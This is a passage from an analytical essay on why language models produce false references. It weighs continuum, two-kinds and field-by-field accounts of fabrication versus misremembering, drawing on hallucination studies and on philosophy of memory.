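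They should also record whether the wrong answers agree with one another. Combined with Kim and colleagues' test, this separates four cases.

| | The wrong answers agree | The wrong answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer sometimes appears | A stronger association probably displaces a fact that the model can produce | The model has a weak link to the fact, or guessed it |
| The right answer never appears | The model has a strong false association, or learned a false record | The model probably guesses from general patterns |

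The overshadowing experiments produced errors of the kind in the top left, where a frequent fact displaced a rare one that the model could still produce with different decoding. GPT-4's answers about the operations research textbook are harder to classify because the title in the question was false, so no author list could be correct. Under a literal reading of the definition, any answer that didn't express doubt would be a confabulation, even though the names GPT-4 gave came from a real and easily identified book.

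Every false title has this problem, so researchers need a candidate target before they can start the test. For the EFL reference, the candidate is *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner*. Researchers would have to repeat the original request in other words and see whether the candidate appeared more often than other papers on few-shot learning. They couldn't ask who wrote the candidate paper, because the question would supply the title the model was supposed to recall. Nobody outside the group that wrote the NeurIPS paper knows the original request or the model, so researchers would need to generate new chimeras under controlled conditions.

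Researchers could also request the complete reference each time instead of one field. If the correct authors, venue and year tended to appear together under the same wording, that would suggest the wording had restored access to a whole record. If each field became correct under a different wording, the model would seem to have separate links to each part. The comparison would have to use a single paper to rule out fame as the cause, since some papers are easier to recall in every field.

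An inherited error would still be difficult to identify. If a model had learned the false "Neuralrgb-d" reference from an earlier preprint, it might give the same authors, title and venue however the question was worded. Only a search of the training data could show that the model had copied the reference rather than invented it.

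## Whether fabrication and misremembering are two kinds or one continuum

Even a complete search of the training data might not settle how to classify an error. The DeepFM reference joins one paper's title to another paper's authors, venue and year. Two people could agree on both sources and still disagree about whether the model misremembered a paper or invented one, because they define those errors differently.

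On the continuum view, one process produces every output, and errors differ only in how much of a real record survives in them. On the two-kinds view, errors differ in whether the model lacks the correct information or has it and fails to use it. On the field view, this distinction applies separately to each field of a reference, so a model can recall the venue and invent the title.

### Errors as the filler in lossy compression

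Lossy compression makes a file smaller by discarding detail. A program that opens a heavily compressed photograph has to fill in something plausible where the detail used to be. Yu, Zheng and Yu (2026), in *Do You Remember?*, apply this idea to language models. Training compresses trillions of tokens into a fixed set of weights, and generating text decompresses them. A hallucination is the filler. They propose the relation

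hallucination ∝ F × (1 − C)

where *F* is the number of outputs that fit the compressed version and *C* is how much of the original information it keeps. (They call *C* the "compression loss", but they also say that a low *C* means much has been lost, so it must measure what remains.)

A rough calculation shows how partial memory could produce a continuum, with no definite point where misremembering ends and fabrication begins. Picking one paper out of 100 million takes about 26.6 bits, since each bit halves the number of candidates. If a model has kept 20 bits about a paper, roughly 95 papers fit, and its output will probably look like a slightly wrong version of the right one. If it has kept 10 bits, nearly 98,000 papers fit, and the output may not resemble any of them in particular.

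The continuum view is simple because it needs no separate mechanism for invention. It also predicts that models hallucinate more about rare facts, which leave weaker traces in the weights. They do, but this is weak evidence for the view, because almost any theory on which models learn frequent facts better would predict the same.

Yu and colleagues experimented on pictures of faces, and the extension of their results to language models is an untested hypothesis. They trained a decoder to rebuild a face from a language model's internal state after the model had processed the picture. The first reconstructions showed a blurred facial contour, as if the model had kept a faint copy. In a later control, the decoder could rebuild clear faces from the model's input data but got only noise from the model's internal states. Yu and colleagues concluded that the contour may have come from what the decoder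 had learned about faces in general.

So a blurred face can be a poor copy of one particular face or a generic face made without any information from it. The EFL reference is ambiguous in the same way. If one paper in 10,000 concerns few-shot learning, knowing the subject provides about 13 bits of information about which paper is meant, and a model can get those bits from the prompt without retaining anything about *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner*. Supporters of the continuum view therefore have to measure how much information came from a particular record, which is harder than measuring resemblance.

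The view also combines the claim that one process produces every output with the claim that the outputs vary smoothly. The first can be true without the second, as in a Hopfield network, where a single process produces distinct blends.

### How large is a part?

A more basic difficulty is that measuring how much of a real record survives requires first deciding what counts as a part. The reference to "Occupational choices and the gender wage gap," an invented American Economic Review paper attributed to Claudia Goldin, shows how much that decision matters.

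| Size of the parts | What is real in the Goldin reference |
|---|---|
| Letters | Everything |
| Words | Everything |
| Phrases | "Gender wage gap" and probably others |
| Fields | The author and the journal, but not the title |
| Pairs of fields | The author with the journal, since Goldin has published there |
| The whole record | Nothing |

The claim that all errors are recombinations of real material is uninformative until its supporters specify the size of the parts. If the parts are small enough, the claim is trivially true, because every sentence recombines real material, including true sentences. It is false if each part is a whole record, since no false reference contains a real record. The similarity scores that researchers use to grade false references have the same weakness, because they depend on the choice to compare titles word by word.

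Fields are the natural unit to count in a reference, but a reference has only about five, so the continuum is reduced to a few steps. Counting whole fields also misses distortions within a field. The "Mineclip" title would count as entirely wrong, although it probably preserves a trace of "Mine your own view".

A better reply is to avoid dividing the output into parts at all. One could compare a model trained on a certain record, *r*, with a model trained on everything except that record:

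I(r) = log₂ [ P(output with r in training) / P(output with r left out) ]

If including the record raises the probability of the exact false reference from one in a million to one in a thousand, its influence is about 10 bits. This graded version of the record-removal test gives the continuum view a definite meaning without requiring us to choose a grain.

Every record in the training data has its own influence on the output, so a single line can't represent them all. In a near miss, one record might contribute 10 bits and the rest almost nothing. In a mosaic (a chimera assembled from several papers), three records might contribute three or four bits each. For an invented title, thousands of papers might each contribute a tiny amount. The near miss and the mosaic could have similar totals and differ only in how concentrated the influence is. An output can therefore move away from misremembering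 either by losing information from its source or by taking in more from other sources, and "how much survives" describes only the first.

### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

Supporters of the two-kinds view classify errors by whether the model has the relevant fact rather than by what the output looks like. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) argue that the distinction matters because the two kinds need different remedies. A model that lacks a fact should look it up or decline to answer, while a better prompt may be enough if the model already has the fact.

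The researchers tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on short trivia questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question six times, once with its most probable answer and five times with a random draw at a low temperature. If none of the six answers was correct, the researchers classed the error as ignorance. If all six were correct, they concluded that the model knew the answer and then changed the prompt to see whether it would make a mistake.

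The mildest change to the prompt added an instruction to answer truthfully. Others put the question in the voice of an invented character, or described a student who only needed to pass a test. The most misleading put three questions with wrong answers before the real one. Across all these prompts, the models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 24% of the questions they had just answered correctly six times. For example, Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

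The researchers then tried to correct both kinds of error without supplying any facts. In 2024 they added an instruction to answer factually regardless of any problems in the text. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used steering, which changes a model's internal state as it answers. They calculated the average difference between the states behind correct and incorrect answers and added it to 48 of the model's attention heads.

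| Method | Errors despite knowledge corrected | Errors from ignorance corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be factual | 9–51% | 1–3% |
| Steering, on TriviaQA | 13–21% | 5–7% |

The gap is large and appeared in every model and setting. But a model that has just answered correctly six times is only a small change away from the correct answer, so almost any adjustment is more likely to restore it. The result would look much the same if the link between a question and its answer simply varied in strength. Steering also failed to correct most of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer.

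Simhi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal state at the end of the answer, to distinguish correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. At the best layers, the classifiers were 60–70% accurate with the misleading examples in the prompt and about 50% accurate with the milder prompts, compared with 33% by chance. The internal states therefore contain some information about the kind of error, but not enough to sort individual errors reliably. Some of that information may reflect how familiar the subject is, because models are more likely to be ignorant about obscure people and places, and other experiments have found internal signals that track whether a name is familiar.

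A classifier that separates two groups doesn't show that there is a gap between them. A classifier trained to distinguish tall people from short ones would work well if the data included nobody of medium height. Simhi and colleagues describe knowledge as a spectrum and say they study only its ends.

In *HACK*, however, only 3–5% of the questions got a mix of correct and wrong answers. One would expect more if knowledge varied smoothly, so this is a good argument for treating fabrication and misremembering as two kinds.

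Some of this gap comes from the method. Suppose that at the standard temperature of 1 a model gives the right answer 90% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. All five draws are then right 94% of the time, up from 59%, so the question is less likely to fall in the middle. Simhi and colleagues report that other temperatures and numbers of answers gave similar labels, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The wording of the prompt matters more. All six answers came from the same kind of prompt, and when the researchers changed it, the model got up to a quarter of the "known" questions wrong. Counting those answers too would have moved these questions into the middle.

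### Knowledge that depends on the question

How much ignorance researchers find therefore depends on which questions they ask. Kim and colleagues' labels have the same limitation, since a model that fails on some paraphrases of a question may answer another correctly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took this much further with 13 models, including some of the strongest available in early 2026.

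They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that Oasis played their first concert at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored, or *encoded*, a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared, then had it either continue the passage or answer a question placed at the end. If the model was right more than half of the time on either task, they counted the fact as encoded. To count a fact as *known*, they required the model to answer four questions correctly without the passage. For the Oasis fact, the answer to two of these was the club and the answer to the other two was the band.

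GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Obscure facts were only slightly less likely to be encoded than popular ones, but the difference in recall often exceeded 25 percentage points.

These figures may not apply to references, because the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour as training data, and a model sees the details of an obscure conference paper far less often. If they did apply, the strongest models would rarely lack the information, and most of their errors would be failures to recall something stored. Nearly all errors would then be of one kind, which would be a surprising result for the two-kinds view.

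The two definitions also exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the four, it would count as knowing only 66% of the facts (0.9⁴). A modest failure rate on individual questions can therefore make it seem that the model stores many facts it can't recall.

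Chimeras raise a different problem for the two-kinds view. Every test described so far starts with a question that has one correct answer, but a chimera has no single correct answer to compare it with. Suppose a model can give complete references for DeepFM and for the paper by Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba when asked about each separately. The chimeric DeepFM reference would then be an error despite knowledge, but it isn't clear which paper the model failed to recall.

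An error can also have a single target record that the model has never seen. When researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, the question identified one real record, but a chatbot that had never seen the title could only guess. Other errors involve knowledge but no single target record, so defining misremembering and fabrication by the target does not separate errors made despite knowledge from errors made out of ignorance.

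In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues add certainty as a second dimension, which gives four categories. One is errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it can produce the correct answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had already described such errors. They show that confidence can't be used as a sign that the model has no better answer, but they don't help to identify what it was trying to recall.

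### Field by field

We could classify each fact in a reference, rather than the whole reference, as fabricated or misremembered. Calderon and colleagues argue for classifying individual facts, though they don't discuss references. A model could have encoded that a paper appeared at ICLR but not that it has five authors, of whom the third is Kaj Bostrom. Chen and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that Qwen2.5-32B represents errors in each field of a reference separately.

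Judging each field of a reference separately avoids having to decide whether the whole reference is misremembered or fabricated. In the MuSR reference, for example, the title is recalled, the venue is wrong, and the author list is partly right. Each field can be tested with its own question, and the results can differ.

The simplest form of the field view, though, in which each field succeeds or fails independently, predicts too few complete successes. Qwen2.5-32B got every field right about 18 times as often as it would have if the fields had been independent. This rules out the simplest form, but not one in which the fields share a cause, such as the paper's fame.

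The DeepFM reference is harder to judge under the field view, because the number of wrong fields depends on which field is assumed to be right. If the title is right, the authors, venue and year are all wrong, but if the authors are right, only the title is wrong. Neither starting point is better, so it makes more sense to judge the links between pairs of fields. Four fields have six links. The three among the authors, venue and year are correct, and the three that join them to the title are false.

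Models can also recall a link better in one direction than the other. Calderon and colleagues found that models were worse at naming the subject of a fact from its object than the reverse, but recognized the correct answer equally well in both directions on a multiple-choice test. A model might therefore name a paper's authors from its title but fail to name the title from the authors. Saying that a model "knows the authors" is incomplete without stating what it was given.

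A reference can match no real paper even when every pair of its fields is correctly linked. In the toy corpus, the chimera (A, T2, V1) had three correct links but matched no paper. The field view classes such a reference as entirely recalled and can't explain what is wrong with it. To do so, it would have to include knowledge of which combinations exist, and that means considering the whole record again.

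### Retained information or a reliable process

Philosophers of memory have argued about a similar boundary in people. Sarah Robins (2016) starts from a well-known experiment in which people study a list of related words that includes "juice" but not "fruit" or "radio". Later, most people reject "radio", but many claim to recognize "fruit", and do so about as often as they recognize words that were on the list.

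People who wrongly recall "fruit" from a list of words must have retained something from the list, or they would have no reason to prefer "fruit" to "radio". Robins calls this misremembering, an error we can explain only by assuming that the person retained information from the event they misrepresent. In confabulation, no information from that event plays a part. She also counts ordinary mix-ups as misremembering, such as recalling that an aunt told a funny story at one party when she told it at another.

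For a chimera, this criterion applies to the record that the reference is supposed to describe, so real parts from elsewhere don't count. The Goldin reference would be a confabulation even though the author, the journal and every word in the title are real, because no such paper exists for the model to retain information from. The DeepFM reference resembles the aunt's story because it moves authors from one paper to another. It would be misremembering if the model retained something about the DeepFM paper and was trying to cite it. A person usually knows which party they are trying to remember, but only the prompt can show which paper a model was trying to cite, and a request for "papers on predicting clicks" doesn't specify one.

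Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, objects that any confabulation can contain a little retained information. He imagines a man with a damaged memory who invents an account of his day but includes one detail he has retained, perhaps only the dress his wife was wearing. By Robins's criterion, that detail would seem to make the whole account a case of misremembering.

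Michaelian instead distinguishes misremembering from confabulation by the reliability of the memory process. A process is reliable if it tends to produce mostly accurate results. Someone misremembers when a reliable process makes a mistake, and confabulates when the process is unreliable. His clinical example is a patient known as SD, who had suffered a severe head injury. Asked what he had done the day before, SD said that he had won a race and received a piece of meat, which was put on his right knee. SD had once been a runner and had injured that knee during a race. SD's answer recombines parts of real events, but the process that produced it was unlikely to give a true account of the previous day.

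By this criterion, a chimera's content matters less than how accurate the process that produced it usually is. In Junichiro Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 was very accurate on highly cited papers, so a chimera about one of them would be misremembering. It was usually wrong about rarely cited papers, so a chimera about one of those would be a confabulation even if it kept the right title and most of the authors. Even a correct reference to a rarely cited paper could be a confabulation. Michaelian accepts this consequence for people, since an unreliable process is sometimes right by luck.

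But the reliability of a process depends on which outputs we assign to it. The model draws tokens in the same way for famous and obscure papers, but this process may be very reliable for references to famous papers and unreliable across all references. This is the problem of grain again, applied to processes instead of parts. The criterion also has no natural cutoff, since a process can be accurate 45% or 55% of the time.

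Michaelian's account still helps with the larger question, because he holds that all remembering is partly "making things up", yet distinguishes misremembering from confabulation. One constructive process can therefore be compatible with two kinds of error, provided it works well in some conditions and badly in others. The dispute with Robins remains open. *Confabulating as Unreliable Imagining* (2020) defends Michaelian's account but concedes that the case for a criterion like hers partly succeeds.

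### Four cases

The disagreements are clearest when each view is applied to the same four errors. The MuSR reference is a near miss, the Goldin reference attributes an invented title to a real author, and the DeepFM reference is a mosaic. The false opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* cites *Begier v. I.R.S.* correctly but wrongly attributes to it a holding about the bankruptcy stay.

| Case | Continuum | Two kinds | Field by field |
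|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss (MuSR) | Close to misremembering | Error despite knowledge if the model can give the real authors and venue, otherwise ignorance | Title recalled, venue wrong, authors partly recalled |
| Real author, invented title (Goldin) | Close to fabrication | Error despite knowledge if the model can name a real Goldin paper on the subject | Author and journal fit together, title invented |
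| Mosaic (DeepFM) | No clear place, because two records contribute | Error despite knowledge if the model can give both references | Each part recalled, but the title linked to the wrong record |
| False holding (*Begier*) | In the middle, or at both ends at once | Error despite knowledge if the model can state the real holding | Citation recalled, holding invented |

Under the continuum view, a reader can classify the near miss from the text alone, because nearly everything in the reference matches one paper. The two-kinds view requires questioning the model first. If no wording of the question produced the real authors or venue, those errors would count as ignorance, even though the paper behind the distorted reference is easy to recognize.

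The two views differ most on the Goldin reference. It contains little from any one record, which puts it near the fabrication end of the continuum. But Goldin has written real papers on this subject, including "A Grand Gender Convergence", which did appear in the American Economic Review. If the user asked for one of her papers on pay and the model could have named that one, the invented title was an error despite knowledge. It would then be the same kind of error as a near miss whose real authors the model can name, even though the near miss distorts a real paper rather than inventing one.

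How the mosaic is classified depends on the question asked. Testing the model's knowledge of each of the two papers may show that it knew both. Looking for a target record turns up two equally good ones. Judging the links between fields gives the most exact description of the error, because it shows that the title came from one paper and the other three fields came together from another. It would also distinguish this mosaic from one whose four fields came from four different papers, whereas the continuum view could place both at the same point.

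The false holding shows the problem with treating an output as a single thing. The citation to *Begier* is completely accurate and the holding has nothing to do with the case, so an average would put the output halfway along the continuum, beside a reference in which every field was slightly wrong. Describing each field separately distinguishes the two. The difference is decisive for a lawyer, who can still find the right case from a slightly wrong citation but who would follow a perfect citation with an invented holding to a case that doesn't support the argument.
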